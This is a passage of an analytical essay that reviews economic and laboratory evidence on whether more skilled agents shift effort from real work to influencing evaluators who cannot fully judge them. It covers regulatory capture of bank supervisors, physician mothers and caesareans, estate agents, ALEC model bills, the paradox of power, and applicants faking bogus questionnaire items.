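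Employees boosted more often when the manager set the pay (55 per cent in a given period, against 36 per cent under equal shares), but they kept most boosts small. About two thirds were worth two tables or fewer, compared with only about a quarter in the first experiment, where nobody was watching. Small boosts raised an employee's share of the money by nearly 4 percentage points. Larger ones did not raise it, apparently because managers discounted them. Supervision thus reduced exaggeration but did not eliminate the small boosts, which were the most profitable.

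Output still fell by about 13 per cent when boosting was possible, from $18.62 to $16.25 a period in groups whose managers set the pay. (Corgnet and colleagues give 14.6 per cent, taking the lower amount as the base.) They estimate that boosting took up only 4.6 per cent of employees' time, and internet use did not differ, so employees must also have added up more slowly or less accurately. This was probably because real work paid less. Another dollar of performance earned an employee 58 cents when boosting was impossible and 39 cents when it was possible.

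Corgnet and colleagues conclude that managers weakened incentives in response to manipulation. Some of the weakening was probably arithmetic. The money to be divided came only from real output, so boosts spread the same money over more recorded dollars, and a manager who paid strictly by the record would have unintentionally paid less for each one. Boosting did not lead many managers to switch to equal pay. They divided the money equally in 22.5 per cent of cases with boosting and 18.7 per cent without, a difference well within chance. Where boosting was possible, production was higher under equal shares than under managers' discretion, but chance could also explain that difference. So the case for equal pay rests mainly on the first experiment, which had no manager to catch anyone boosting.

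Corgnet and Rodriguez-Lara had predicted the weaker incentives with their model. In the 2012 version of their paper, they link them to cases where only the agent bears the cost of influence. Boosting also reduced output, but managers could not respond with the strong, manipulation-proof contract that is sometimes best in the model, because they could only divide the money afterwards and could not commit to terms in advance. The experiment therefore bears on the model's case for weak incentives but does not test its case for strong ones.

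Changing the return changes how much people try to influence the manager a good deal, but some influence continued even when it earned nothing. More than a third of employees on equal pay boosted in a given period. An earlier working version, *On the Merit of Equal Pay* (Corgnet, Martin and colleagues, 2015), predicted that equal shares would deter influence. It suggested status as a reason they did not do so completely, since people may want to look good in front of the manager even if their pay cannot change.

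Corgnet and colleagues cite a laboratory experiment on flattery by Robin and others (2014), in which managers set workers' pay after seeing both their performance and their opinions on matters unrelated to work. Workers who expressed opinions like their manager's earned more.

Evidence from companies is consistent with people moving effort when the returns change. Padded queries fell at the medical-device company after it halved its quota. Wu (2017) found that reporters at a Chinese newspaper did better work when editors at two levels shared the editorial decisions. A reporter in that position has less to gain from courting any one editor.

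### Differences in skill

These experiments varied the returns to influence but not people's abilities. They are good evidence that people substitute one kind of effort for the other, but they cannot show whether the same person would do more influencing after becoming better at the job. Testing that would require changing people's skill, or at least comparing otherwise similar people whose skill differs for reasons unrelated to their honesty or ambition.

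The first laboratory experiment has some incidental evidence on skill, from the 56 students who could boost and were on proportional pay. Those who had scored better on an earlier test of adding up boosted less. The two-activity model predicts this when influence skill stays the same, since a boost was worth 40 cents to everybody but a fast adder gave up more real output for it. But students who scored higher on a test of cognitive reflection, which measures whether people stop to check a tempting answer, boosted more and produced less. Where boosting was impossible, high scorers on the same test had produced more. These are only correlations in a small sample, but they suggest that skill at a task and general cleverness can have opposite effects on boosting.

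The Chinese experiment provides even less evidence on this point. A shared hometown may make an evaluator easier to influence, which resembles an increase in skill at influencing, but it does not come with greater ability to do the work. The final comparisons also exclude the graduates who left for graduate school or passed the regular exam, who were probably among the most able.

De Janvry and colleagues also mention a study of the Nigerian civil service by Rasul and Rogger, who found that offices with more incentives and monitoring completed fewer public projects, and that the pattern was stronger among experienced bureaucrats. Officials may learn how to satisfy the monitoring without finishing the project, which would be the kind of growth in influence skill the argument requires. The pattern could also arise because managers step up monitoring where projects are already failing and experienced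 staff get the harder projects.

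## Whether an evaluator who is outgrown sees less of the real quality

The second premise is that an evaluator sees less of the real quality as the capability gap widens. Even if this is true, a manager who cannot follow an analyst's report does not have to approve it. *Regulatory Capture by Sophistication* (Hakenes and Schnabel, 2013) shows when a regulator who understands less than a bank will approve the bank anyway.

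They took the phrase from the economist Martin Hellwig. Before the 2008 financial crisis, international rules increasingly let banks use their own risk models to calculate how much capital (their owners' money) they needed to absorb losses. Some banks ran their capital down to 2 per cent of their assets. Hellwig thought the models had so impressed regulators that they forgot how far a bank's interests can differ from the public's. Hakenes and Schnabel offer another explanation, in which regulators behave rationally and remain aware of that difference.

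### Arguments drawn from an urn

In their model a bank is either good or bad. A good bank stays out of trouble with probability 0.8 and a bad one with probability 0.2. Half of all banks are good, and only the bank knows which kind it is. Strict regulation costs society 4.4 whatever happens, while a crisis at a loosely regulated bank costs 10. If the regulator believes that a bank is good with probability q, the expected cost of leaving it alone is

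10 × (0.8 − 0.6q)

This is below 4.4 only if q is above 0.6. A regulator who knows only that half of banks are good will therefore regulate strictly unless the bank gives it a reason not to.

The bank finds its reasons by drawing balls from an urn. A green ball is an argument against strict regulation, such as a reassuring stress test, and a red ball is an argument for it. In a good bank's urn 80 per cent of the balls are green, and in a bad bank's 20 per cent. The bank pays for each draw, puts back the balls that don't help, and can keep drawing until it finds one worth showing. Avoiding regulation is worth 20 times the average cost of a draw, so most banks are willing to search for a while. But a bad bank needs, on average, four times as many draws as a good one to find a green ball, and draws cost some banks more than others, so more bad banks than good ones decide the search is not worth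 the money. A green ball is therefore mild evidence that the bank is good.

Each ball also carries a number between 0 and 1 for the complexity of the argument. A bank with a sophistication of 0.7 can use only balls numbered up to 0.7. Suppose for now that the regulator can follow every argument. If it accepted any green ball, nearly all good banks and 94 per cent of bad ones would produce one, and its belief that the bank is good would rise only from 0.5 to about 0.515. So the regulator accepts only arguments above a minimum complexity, 0.432 in this example, which makes useful balls rarer and the search longer. About 99 per cent of good banks and 66 per cent of bad ones then find an acceptable green ball, and the regulator's belief reaches 0.6.

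This regulator understands everything and still approves two thirds of the bad banks. Setting a higher minimum for the complexity of arguments would screen them better, but the regulator could not stick to it, because a slightly simpler argument would still be convincing once made. The minimum therefore settles where approving a bank and regulating it cost society the same on average. Hakenes and Schnabel remark that society might do best if the regulator could commit to not listening at all.

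### When the regulator has something to hide

If banks become more sophisticated and the regulator can still follow all their arguments, the same banks win approval. A bank with a sophistication of 0.9 has more arguments to choose from than a bank at 0.7, but the regulator raises the minimum for approval by the same 0.2.

In Hakenes and Schnabel's model, a regulator who understands less than the bank makes decisions that are just as good, as long as the regulator is willing to admit it. A regulator who can follow arguments only up to a difficulty of 0.5 tells the bank not to bring anything harder and lowers the minimum difficulty to 0.232. The acceptable range is as wide as before, so a green ball within it is as hard to find.

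The problem arises when regulators care about looking capable, which they do in the full model because their later salaries depend on how sophisticated they seem. Half of them can follow every argument, half can follow arguments only up to a complexity of 0.5, and the bank does not know which kind it faces. A regulator who can follow everything will either accept an argument or refute it, so asking for a simpler one reveals that a regulator belongs to the less sophisticated half. Less sophisticated regulators therefore approve any argument complex enough to pass for a good one. Banks know this and start to show red balls numbered between 0.5 and 0.7, which are evidence against the banks that half of regulators cannot understand.

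The formulas in the paper, with its own numbers and a bank at 0.7, give the following results.

| Regulator | Complexity accepted | Good banks approved | Bad banks approved | Share of approved banks that are good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows everything, and banks know it | 0.432–0.7 | 99% | 66% | 60% |
| Follows up to 0.5 and admits it | 0.232–0.5 | 99% | 66% | 60% |
| Follows everything, but banks are unsure | 0.327–0.7 | 99% | 66% | 60% |
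| Follows up to 0.5 and hides it | 0.327–0.7 | nearly 100% | 95% | 51% |

A yes-or-no decision doesn't give a direct measure of v, but the difference between a good bank's and a bad bank's chance of approval serves the same purpose. For the regulator who hides the gap in sophistication, this difference is 33 percentage points when the bank and the regulator are both at 0.5. It falls to 4 points when the bank reaches 0.7, and to half a point at 0.94, where the regulator can no longer follow any of the arguments that pass. So a fairly modest rise in the agent's skill can make visibility collapse, but only if the bank is more sophisticated than the regulator and admitting this would hurt the regulator's career. Otherwise, visibility doesn't change.

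Banks in the model cannot improve, so the model describes what the regulator sees and leaves open how a bank would divide its effort between improving and influencing the regulator. But a bank that could improve would gain little by doing so under a regulator who approves 95 per cent of bad banks.

Some dispute that any of this helps to explain the financial crisis. The Institute of Economic Affairs, a British free-market think tank, has discussed a paper in which the Institute of International Finance, a banking association, argues that banks' own models cannot have been to blame because most banks began using them only in 2008. That argument applies to models of credit risk, but the rules had allowed banks to use their own models of market risk since 1996.

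### What an outgrown evaluator can do

An evaluator's simplest defence is to reject any argument they cannot follow. This works well in the model. Each bank approved by a regulator who hides a lack of understanding costs society 4.9 on average, compared with 4.4 if the regulator had ignored all arguments and regulated every bank. Hakenes and Schnabel therefore favour simpler rules, such as a minimum ratio of capital to total assets, which a supervisor can enforce without judging a risk model. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, has also moved in this direction. GlobalCapital's *Basel isn't trying to fix bank models, it wants them gone* describes a proposal to curb banks' own models of credit risk, as part of an overhaul of rules covering about 70 per cent of the assets of large, sophisticated banks.

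But regulators have to be willing to refuse an argument because it is too hard, which looks a lot like admitting ignorance. Hakenes and Schnabel therefore also suggest protecting regulators from career pressure and paying them enough to attract people who can keep up with the banks.

Refusing complex arguments also does less harm in the model than it usually would in practice. A good bank can show its quality as easily with simple arguments as with complex ones, so it loses nothing when the regulator insists on simple ones. In many jobs, though, the best work is also the hardest to explain. A journal editor who rejects every proof that is too difficult to follow will never be fooled by a clever fake, but mathematicians will have less reason to attempt difficult proofs. In the two-activity model, this editor lowers both the return to influence (b) and the visibility of the most advanced work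 (v), so the net effect could go either way. Tai's *Regulatory Capture and Quality* describes a different drawback. In its model, an industry can shift a regulator's preferences, for example by producing information that also improves regulation. The industry produces that information partly because it might win the regulator over, so a regulator whom nobody can win over is not always best.

Another defence is to ignore the methods and look at the results, as a patient can tell that a fever has gone without knowing any pharmacology. This works where results come quickly and depend mostly on the quality of the work, and bank supervision meets neither condition well. In the model, one good bank in five fails and one bad bank in five survives. The formulas imply that after a crisis at an approved bank, the estimated chance that its regulator was sophisticated falls only from 50 to 43 per cent.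 Asking for a simpler argument would have cut it to zero, so a regulator who cares about reputation would rather risk the crisis than ask.

The third defence is that checking is often easier than producing. Finding two prime numbers whose product is 8,633 takes some trial and error, but confirming that 89 and 97 work takes about a minute. Most computer scientists believe that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but very slow to find. Hakenes and Schnabel leave this possibility out, since an argument in their model takes as much sophistication to follow as to produce. If following an argument took only 70 per cent as much sophistication as producing it, a regulator at 0.5 could follow arguments up to 0.71, and a bank at 0.7 would have no chance to bluff. A bank that kept improving would eventually pass that limit, unless the regulator improved with it.

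How much easier checking is depends on the kind of claim. The advantage is greatest when the work comes with everything needed to test it, as a machine-checked proof does. It is much smaller for claims like "this bank is safe" or "nobody would have paid more for this house", because the evaluator has to think of what the agent may have missed or left out. A single flaw refutes such a claim, but failing to find one proves little if the evaluator does not know where to look.

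Finally, agents and evaluators usually meet more than once. In the model they meet only once, and a bank that shows a red ball to a regulator who can read it gets only the regulation it would have faced without any argument. If a bank caught bluffing lost the regulator's trust for years, far fewer banks would bluff. But a bank whose red ball persuaded the regulator would also learn which kind of regulator it is dealing with, and could bluff with more confidence next time.

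### Patients and sellers who know the trade

A direct test of the premise would have the same agents judged by evaluators who differ only in how much they understand. Childbirth in the United States comes fairly close to this. An obstetrician typically earns about $370 to $500 more for a caesarean section than for a vaginal delivery, and a woman in labour has little chance to get a second opinion. Johnson and Rehavi (2016), in *Physicians Treating Physicians*, compared mothers who were physicians with other mothers from educated families.

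They begin with a model in which the obstetrician does not know whether the patient can judge the advice. An informed patient refuses unnecessary surgery and thinks less of the doctor for suggesting it, so bad advice carries a penalty, which a bluffing bank does not face. In the simplest version, the obstetrician recommends surgery to patients whose need for it falls short of the proper clinical threshold by as much as

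(1 − p)π / 2p

where p is the chance that the patient is informed and π is the extra profit from surgery. At p = 0.25 the shortfall is 1.5π, and at p = 0.75 it is only about 0.17π. A patient who merely looks likely to understand therefore gets much better advice.

The main data cover first births in California from 1996 to 2005, among women aged 24 to 45 in families where at least one parent had a college degree. Outside the hospitals owned by one large health insurer, there were 2,766 births to physicians and about 494,000 to other mothers. After adjusting for age, education, medical risks and other differences, Johnson and Rehavi found that physicians were 2.1 percentage points, or about 7 per cent, less likely to have a caesarean. The whole difference came from caesareans that doctors decided on during labour. Most of the difference remained when Johnson and Rehavi compared mothers within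 the same hospital.

In Texas, where the gap was 2.8 points, the researchers also knew most physicians' specialties. Physician mothers in fields such as surgery, anaesthesiology, paediatrics and obstetrics had a rate about 4 points lower than non-physicians. The rate for physicians in other specialties was only about 1 point lower, although every American medical student spends some time in obstetrics.

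The insurer's own hospitals pay most of their doctors a salary and bear the cost of surgery, so both the hospital and its doctors gain from avoiding caesareans. Among mothers who were not physicians, the caesarean rate was about 5 percentage points lower there than elsewhere. Mothers who were physicians had about the same adjusted rate in both settings. The doctor's incentives thus seem to have affected treatment mainly when the patient could not judge it.

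Physicians who gave birth outside the insurer's hospitals also had fewer infections and severe tears, and their babies did at least as well as others, so they were probably not just accepting more risk to avoid an operation. Johnson and Rehavi consider several other explanations. If physicians avoided surgery because time off work is expensive for them, self-employed women should do the same, and they don't. Fear of lawsuits could explain the difference only if it varied with the patient's specialty. They cannot entirely rule out professional courtesy, meaning that obstetricians take more trouble over colleagues.

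This is good evidence that an evaluator who knows less sees less of the real quality, and some evidence that checking work takes less skill than doing it. Many paediatricians and anaesthetists could not perform a caesarean, but they apparently know enough to question the need for one. But the group with relevant knowledge also includes obstetricians, so the study does not show how little knowledge is enough. The results for other specialties suggest that general medical training is not enough.

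The study is weaker evidence of influence. A patient has to consent to surgery, so her doctor's advice does influence her judgment. But Johnson and Rehavi observed the treatments, not the advice, and a doctor can recommend a profitable operation without spending extra effort on persuasion. The capability gap also varied because the patients differed, so the study doesn't show whether the same patients would have judged less well if their doctors had become more skilled.

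Estate agents provide a similar comparison because they sometimes sell their own homes. If an agent keeps 1.5 per cent of the price, holding out for another $10,000 earns the agent $150 and the owner more than $9,000, so the agent has reason to recommend the first decent offer. Levitt and Syverson (2008), in *Market Distortions When Agents Are Better Informed*, found that agents' own homes sold for 3.7 per cent more than comparable homes belonging to clients (about $11,000 on a $300,000 house) and stayed on the market 9.5 days longer. The distortion was larger where agents had a greater informational advantage, as the premise would predict.

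Every seller knows the price their house sold for, but not the price that a little more patience would have brought, so seeing the result does not help much without something to compare it with. The study's figures come from sales and do not include what agents told their clients or what clients thought of their agents. Agents may have talked clients into quick sales, or they may have worked harder on their own houses because they kept the whole gain. The houses agents buy for themselves may also be better in ways that the researchers could not observe. The study is therefore evidence that better-informed agents serve themselves, but it does not show whether they influenced their clients' judgment to do so.

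### Evaluators without time to read

An evaluator can also fall behind for lack of time. Many American state legislators work part-time with almost no staff. An Oregon representative described a staff of two, a wife who worked half-time and an aide who came in three days a week. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative group funded mostly by companies, offers such legislators ready-made "model bills", research and expert witnesses. The companies can effectively veto what goes into the bills, and their lawyers often write them.

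*Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2014) used a leaked internal scorecard that credited ALEC with 231 state laws in 1995 and a survey of legislators from the same year. A statistical model predicted that the state whose legislators spent the least time on policy, relative to campaigning and constituents' problems, would pass 14 ALEC bills, and the state whose legislators spent the most would pass about two. A more typical difference between states (one standard deviation) went with nearly three extra bills, in a year when the median state passed three.

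Hertel-Fernandez also compared 1,236 legislators in ten states with others in the same state. Those who chaired or vice-chaired no committee, and so had less staff and expertise to call on, drew about 17 per cent of the bills they sponsored from ALEC, compared with 7 per cent for those with three or more such posts. The predicted gap was much wider among the most conservative legislators, at 35 against 10 per cent, and undetectable among the most liberal. However, the model terms that directly test whether ideology strengthens the effect of scarce resources are not significant, so the evidence that the gap depends on ideology is weaker than these predictions suggest.

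The evidence is correlational and covers one year. Junior legislators differ from committee chairs in more than staff, and states that had already passed ALEC's bills might have had fewer left to pass. *Model Bills, State Imitation, and the Political Safeguards of Federalism* compares the text of more than 2,400 state bills with over 1,000 model bills, and warns against making sweeping claims about special interests without also measuring where else legislators get their laws.

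It is also unclear whether the legislators misjudged the bills. Hertel-Fernandez builds on the view that effective lobbyists mostly subsidise the work of politicians who already agree with them. A busy conservative who wants to cut business taxes and receives a competent bill for doing so has saved some work and may have understood the bill. The best sign that some legislators did misjudge bills is a remark by Patrick Hope, a progressive legislator in Virginia, about progressive colleagues who had sponsored ALEC bills. "We don't know what we don't know," Hope said, adding that a bill could become law before its sponsors found out what it did. Legislators like these are evaluators who failed to understand what they were evaluating. But this evidence is an anecdote, and the study's figures measure how often legislators used the bills, not whether they would have rejected them after a closer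 reading.

Bank supervision provides clearer evidence of influence. *The Manipulation of Basel Risk-Weights* (Mariathasan and Merrouche, 2014) followed 115 banks in 21 countries that eventually won approval to calculate credit risk with their own models. After approval, banks reported less risk for each dollar of assets, which reduced the capital they had to hold. Neither changes in the mix of assets nor better measurement alone could explain the fall. It was largest among banks that were short of capital, which had the most to gain, and in countries where the law gave supervisors little support or where each supervisor had many such banks to watch. These banks were influencing their supervisors by changing the figures used to judge them. The supervisors with the most banks to watch may have seen the least, but where the law was weak, supervisors may have seen the problem and lacked the power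 to act.

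## Whether skill raises the return to influence faster than the return to work

In the two-activity model, if productivity rises as fast as visibility falls, the analyst shifts towards influence only if skill at influencing also grows. The third premise is that this skill does grow. The best theoretical reason to doubt that skill tilts people towards influence comes from the economics of conflict, which studies people who can either produce goods or fight over what others have produced.

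### The paradox of power

The economist Jack Hirshleifer argued in 1991 that when a richer and a poorer side fight, the poorer side often improves its relative position because it has more reason to fight. He called this the paradox of power, since one might expect the richer side to grow richer still.

Suppose two clans farm neighbouring valleys, one with 60 workers and the other with 40. A worker who farms grows one sack of grain, and a worker who fights grows none. All the grain is open to seizure, and the clans end up dividing it according to their numbers of fighters, G₁ and G₂. The first clan's share is

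G₁^m / (G₁^m + G₂^m)

The exponent m is the decisiveness of fighting. When m is 1, a clan with 10 per cent more fighters than its neighbour gets 52 per cent of the grain. When m is 6, it gets 64 per cent. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006), in *Economics of Conflict*, solve this model and find that both clans send the same number of people to fight:

G = m/(m + 1) × (average number of workers per clan)

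With m = 1, each clan sends 25 workers, which is 42 per cent of the larger clan and 62.5 per cent of the smaller one. The other 50 workers grow 50 sacks, and each clan takes 25. The larger clan grew 35 of the sacks, so it loses ten to the smaller one.

Neither clan gains by changing its number of fighters. If a clan added one, its share would rise from a half to 26/51, but the harvest would shrink by a sack, and the clan would get 24.98 sacks instead of 25. If it removed one, it would also get 24.98. The result depends only on the size of the harvest and the number of fighters on each side, so it is the same for both clans. The larger clan therefore has no more reason than the smaller one to add a fighter, and its extra people all farm.

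The result weakens as fighting becomes more decisive. Both clans send more people to fight, until at m = 4 the smaller clan has sent all 40. At higher m, the larger clan can outnumber it. But the larger clan's share of the grain does not reach 60 per cent, its share of the population, until m is a little over 6, and by then the clans have only about 17 sacks left to divide. Durham and colleagues likewise conclude that the richer side gains relative to the poorer side only when conflict is decisive enough. The equal split also depends on the clans being indifferent to risk and on grain being equally useful whoever grew it. Garfinkel and Skaperdas note that without these assumptions the richer side has the better chance of winning.

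In *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?*, Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (1998) tested the model in 24 laboratory experiments with 279 subjects and found support for the paradox.

The argument about capable agents concerns workers' skill rather than their number. Garfinkel and Skaperdas also consider a side that is more productive per worker. In the table below, both clans have 60 workers and m is 1. The last row drops Garfinkel and Skaperdas's assumption that everyone fights equally well.

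| Skilled clan | Its fighters | Other clan's fighters | Total harvest | Skilled clan's take | Other clan's take |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No better than the other | 30 | 30 | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| Twice as good at farming | 26.4 | 37.3 | 90 | 37.3 | 52.7 |
| Twice as good at farming and at fighting | 22.5 | 45 | 90 | 45 | 45 |

A clan that becomes twice as good at farming fights less, because each fighter could now grow two sacks of grain instead of one, while its neighbour fights more because there is more grain to take. The skilled clan grows three quarters of the combined harvest but receives two fifths of it. In *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets*, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2025) say that the more productive side has a comparative disadvantage in grabbing. They note that for much of history warriors, knights and lords lived better than the peasants who fed them, although the better-paid side can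 sometimes be the more productive one too. Both surveys suggest that influence activities inside organisations can follow a similar pattern.

The last row is stronger evidence against the argument about capable agents. Here fighting skill keeps up with farming skill, as the third premise requires, but the skilled clan sends even fewer people to fight. It can now get half the grain with half as many fighters as its neighbour. Because it gets a larger share of the harvest, it also loses more from each sack that nobody grows. So in a fight over a common harvest, the third premise could be true and the most skilful people would still do the least fighting.

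### Why a rival is not an evaluator

The clans resemble workplaces where colleagues divide a fixed bonus pool, since whatever one gains the others lose. The faster adders in the experiment by Corgnet and colleagues, who shared such a pool, boosted less, as the paradox predicts.

In the two-activity model, the analyst's grade is a sum, so an hour of flattery adds the same amount whether the report is good or bad. The clan's take is its share multiplied by the size of the harvest, so fighting gains it little when the harvest is small. The clan's payoff is therefore closer to the version of the analyst's grade in which influence multiplies visible quality and skill does not change the division of time.

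Rival clans also fight back, so much of one clan's fighting effort only offsets the other's, and each clan's best choice depends on its neighbour's. An evaluator may be sceptical, but does not usually try to win the analyst's grade. Stealing grain requires no knowledge of farming, whereas much of the knowledge that improves a report also helps its writer defend it to an evaluator.

Some contests involve both a rival and an evaluator. Two litigants argue before a judge, or two lobbies before a minister. Skaperdas and Vaidya have a formula for such cases, which for a party with truth on its side comes to

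odds of winning = [π/(1 − π)] × [ψ/(1 − ψ)] × (ratio of the two sides' efforts)^m

Here ψ measures how much easier it is to find evidence for a true claim than for a false one, which Skaperdas and Vaidya also read as the judge's ability to tell the difference. The other term, π, is how far the judge leaned towards that party before hearing anything. If the judge has no leaning, m is 1 and ψ is 0.8, the party in the wrong has to put in four times as much effort to have an even chance. If ψ is 0.5, the truth gives no advantage and the party that puts in more effort has the better chance. A biased judge can also remove the truth's advantage, since a π of 0.2 for the truthful party exactly cancels a ψ of 0.8. Skaperdas and Vaidya mention work on regulators of finance and pharmaceuticals who came to think like the industries they were supposed to supervise.

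In this formula, a low ψ has the same effect as low visibility in the analyst's case, and skill enters through the contestants' efforts. The formula does not imply that the party with the better case is the worse advocate. A firm with excellent engineers may also have excellent lawyers, and then the paradox of power is little help in predicting how it will behave before a regulator.

Sabotage, which lowers a rival's result instead of raising one's own, is closer to the clans' fighting. In a match between two judo fighters, only the difference between their performances matters. If an hour spent learning to obstruct an opponent lowers the opponent's performance as much as an hour of ordinary training raises a mediocre fighter's, the mediocre fighter has no reason to prefer training. A gifted fighter does, because they improve faster. Similarly, a weak football team has more to gain from fouling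 a strong team than the strong team has from fouling it. This holds only if more skilled competitors are no better at sabotage. A successful foul also doesn't necessarily deceive anybody. The score still correctly records the goals, so the foul is a form of influence only if it works by misleading the referee.

### Where talented people go

Hirshleifer's clans fight equally well however good they are at farming. William Baumol's *Entrepreneurship: Productive, Unproductive, and Destructive* (1990) assumes something closer to the opposite, that enterprising people can turn their talents to almost anything. Baumol argues that societies differ less in how many such people they have than in what those people do, which depends on what the society rewards. In ancient Rome, a man of standing could respectably get rich from land, moneylending or public office, but trade and industry were beneath him.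 In imperial China, ambitious families prepared their sons for the civil service examinations because an official's post brought prestige and many chances for corruption.

Skaperdas and Vaidya use Baumol's examples to explain why people were sometimes slow to adopt useful inventions. The Romans had the water mill by the first century AD, but it was not widely used until the eleventh. Skaperdas and Vaidya also cite a model by Gonzalez (2005) in which people turn down a better technology, even though it is free, because being more productive would weaken them in the struggle over output. Unlike the people in that model, the clan in the table that becomes better at farming still gains 7 sacks, though its neighbour gains nearly 23.

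Kevin Murphy, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny argue in *The Allocation of Talent* (1991) that the ablest people go where they can spread their advantage over the largest scale. A slightly better head of a large firm improves the work of thousands of people, while a slightly better carpenter improves only the tables he makes. If lawsuits and political favours offer such scale and business does not, perhaps because markets are small or property is insecure, the ablest people will go into rent seeking, which is effort spent on getting a larger share of existing wealth.

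Their account depends on how quickly rewards rise with ability in each occupation. Suppose an engineer of ability A earns 10 × A and a litigator of the same ability earns 2 × A². Anyone with an ability below 5 earns more as an engineer, and anyone above 5 earns more as a litigator. If the formulas were swapped, the ablest people would be engineers. Greater ability can therefore favour either occupation, and the third premise amounts to a claim that the return to influence rises faster with ability than the return to work.

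Murphy and his co-authors found that countries where more students took engineering grew faster, and countries where more took law grew more slowly. This is suggestive, but growth could itself draw students into engineering, and law is a poor proxy for rent seeking because lawyers also enforce the contracts that businesses need. Skaperdas and Vaidya acknowledge that litigation and lobbying help to uncover the truth, although they can also spread deliberate misinformation. The theory is also about the choice of a career, which people make a few times in their lives, not about how an engineer divides the working day between design work and pleasing a manager.

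### Applicants who claim the impossible

Job applications provide some of the best evidence on whether able people do more to influence their evaluators. An applicant who exaggerates on a questionnaire raises their score without becoming a better candidate, but it is hard to identify who has exaggerated. Levashina, Morgeson and Campion solved this in *They Don't Do It Often, But They Do It Well* (2009) by asking applicants about things that do not exist.

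The sample was 17,368 candidates for entry-level professional jobs in the US government. Each candidate answered 88 questions about past experiences and habits. Three were bogus items that asked how often the candidate had used a non-existent government form, a fictitious budgeting method called the Wentzel Technique, and a made-up approach to conflict in teams. These answers did not count towards the score. The candidates also took a test of job knowledge, covering subjects such as economics, history and geography, and a test of verbal ability. The instructions warned that they could lose the job for a false answer.

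About 24 per cent claimed experience of at least one thing that does not exist. In the table, every test has an average score of about 100 and a standard deviation of 10.

| Bogus items claimed | Applicants | Questionnaire score | Job knowledge | Verbal ability | Correlation of questionnaire with job knowledge | Correlation of questionnaire with verbal ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13,212 | 98.9 | 100.9 | 101.1 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
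| One | 2,830 | 102.3 | 97.8 | 97.6 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Two | 1,217 | 105.3 | 95.7 | 94.8 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| Three | 109 | 108.2 | 89.4 | 83.6 | 0.40 | 0.39 |

The applicants who faked more scored higher on the questionnaire and lower on both tests of ability. This agrees with the paradox of power. Levashina and colleagues suggest that able candidates expect to do well anyway, so the possible gain is not worth the risk of getting caught. They cite studies in which students with lower grades were also more likely to cheat.

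Among those who did fake, however, more able people tended to score higher on the questionnaire, and the link was stronger in the groups that faked more. Levashina and colleagues conclude that able people are less willing to fake but better at it. This explains why earlier studies disagreed. More able people faked better when researchers told them to fake, but when they had a free choice, they usually faked less, or no more than anyone else.

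The second half of this conclusion is weaker than it looks in the table. A correlation tends to be higher in a more varied group, and the standard deviation of verbal ability was 19.8 among the heaviest fakers, who claimed all three items, compared with 8.8 among the honest applicants. Allowing for this, ten more points of job knowledge went with 1.8 more points on the questionnaire among the honest and 3.0 among the heaviest fakers. For verbal ability the figures were almost the same, at 2.2 and 2.1. Levashina and colleagues also tested whether faking strengthened the link between ability and the questionnaire score, and found a clear effect for job knowledge but not a significant one for verbal ability (p = 0.19).

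The reported averages and correlations also give a rough idea of how much faking raised scores. Among applicants whose job knowledge was one standard deviation below average, those who claimed two bogus items scored about 7 points more on the questionnaire than honest ones. Among applicants one standard deviation above average, the gap was nearly 9 points. If the whole gap came from faking, the return to influence was about a quarter higher for the abler group. Whether that would be enough to shift effort towards influence depends on how much more the abler applicants would have produced in the job, which the questionnaire did not measure.

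Bogus items also catch crude faking best. Someone who exaggerates the size of a project they led counts as honest in this study. Only 2 per cent of applicants said they had used the non-existent form, which a recruiter could easily check, and their verbal scores were especially low. The vague question about conflict in teams caught 21 per cent, whose scores were closer to everyone else's. Levashina and colleagues take this as some support for the idea that abler people fake in less detectable ways. If so, the study underestimates how much abler people fake.

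Some of the fakers made little effort to deceive. The researchers read the answers of 50 applicants who claimed to use the Wentzel Technique often or very often. The question asked for details, but 44 per cent left the space blank and 14 per cent indicated that they did not know the technique. One wrote, "Don't know what the technique is, but have most likely used it often." Levashina and colleagues think that such answers were intentional. But a group with an average verbal score of 83.6 probably includes some people who misread the questions or rushed through them, which would make fakers look less able than they are.

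### Skill at faking when everyone has to fake

Another way to measure influence skill is to remove the choice of whether to use it. In *The “g” in Faking* (2018), 210 people recruited online filled in personality questionnaires as if they were applying for a dream job as a pilot, a tour guide or a radio or television announcer. People who do these jobs had rated how important each trait is, which gave the researchers a rough set of best answers. Claiming the maximum on every trait would not work, because each job needs some traits much more than others.

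Each applicant received two scores. The first, shape, measures whether the applicant's answers rose and fell in the same places as the ideal profile. The second, elevation, measures whether the answers were about right on average. General knowledge was the best predictor of shape (standardised coefficient 0.50), followed by the ability to recognise emotions in faces (0.32) and general mental ability (0.22). Together they explained 39 per cent of the variation in shape between applicants, but none of them predicted elevation.

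This is the most direct support for the third premise in these studies, because it suggests that some of what makes people good at their jobs also helps them seem good at their jobs. For example, knowing what pilots do helps a person imitate one. The researchers also suggest, but did not test, that personality tests may predict job performance partly because the tests measure how well people can fake them. If so, an employer could be fooled about applicants' personalities and still hire the better applicants.

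The measurements are rough, though. The shape score had a reliability of only 0.33, where values above 0.7 are usually acceptable, so the coefficients come from a statistical model that corrects for a lot of noise. No job was at stake, and the study excluded the 89 of 299 participants who failed an attention check. The result also concerns general knowledge, whereas getting better at a specific skill, such as flying an aeroplane, may not make someone better at describing the ideal pilot.

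The same distinction may explain why, in the laboratory, fast adders boosted less and reflective thinkers boosted more. Practice at one task makes an hour spent on it more valuable but barely changes the ability to influence, as when the skilled clan becomes better only at farming. Cleverness helps with both work and influence. Arguments that assume influence skill keeps up with productive skill are therefore more plausible for agents with general abilities than for specialists.

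Buehl and Melchers (2017), in *Individual Difference Variables and the Occurrence and Effectiveness of Faking Behavior*, found no sign in two studies that faking did more for able interviewees than for others, though they had expected it to. In principle, interviews should favour clever fakers even more, because interviewees have to answer on the spot.

The first was a survey of 222 psychology students, many of them with jobs, about their behaviour in past interviews. Those who scored higher on a short intelligence test reported slightly less faking (a correlation of −0.19). Faking was unrelated to how many of the students' interviews had succeeded, whatever their test scores.

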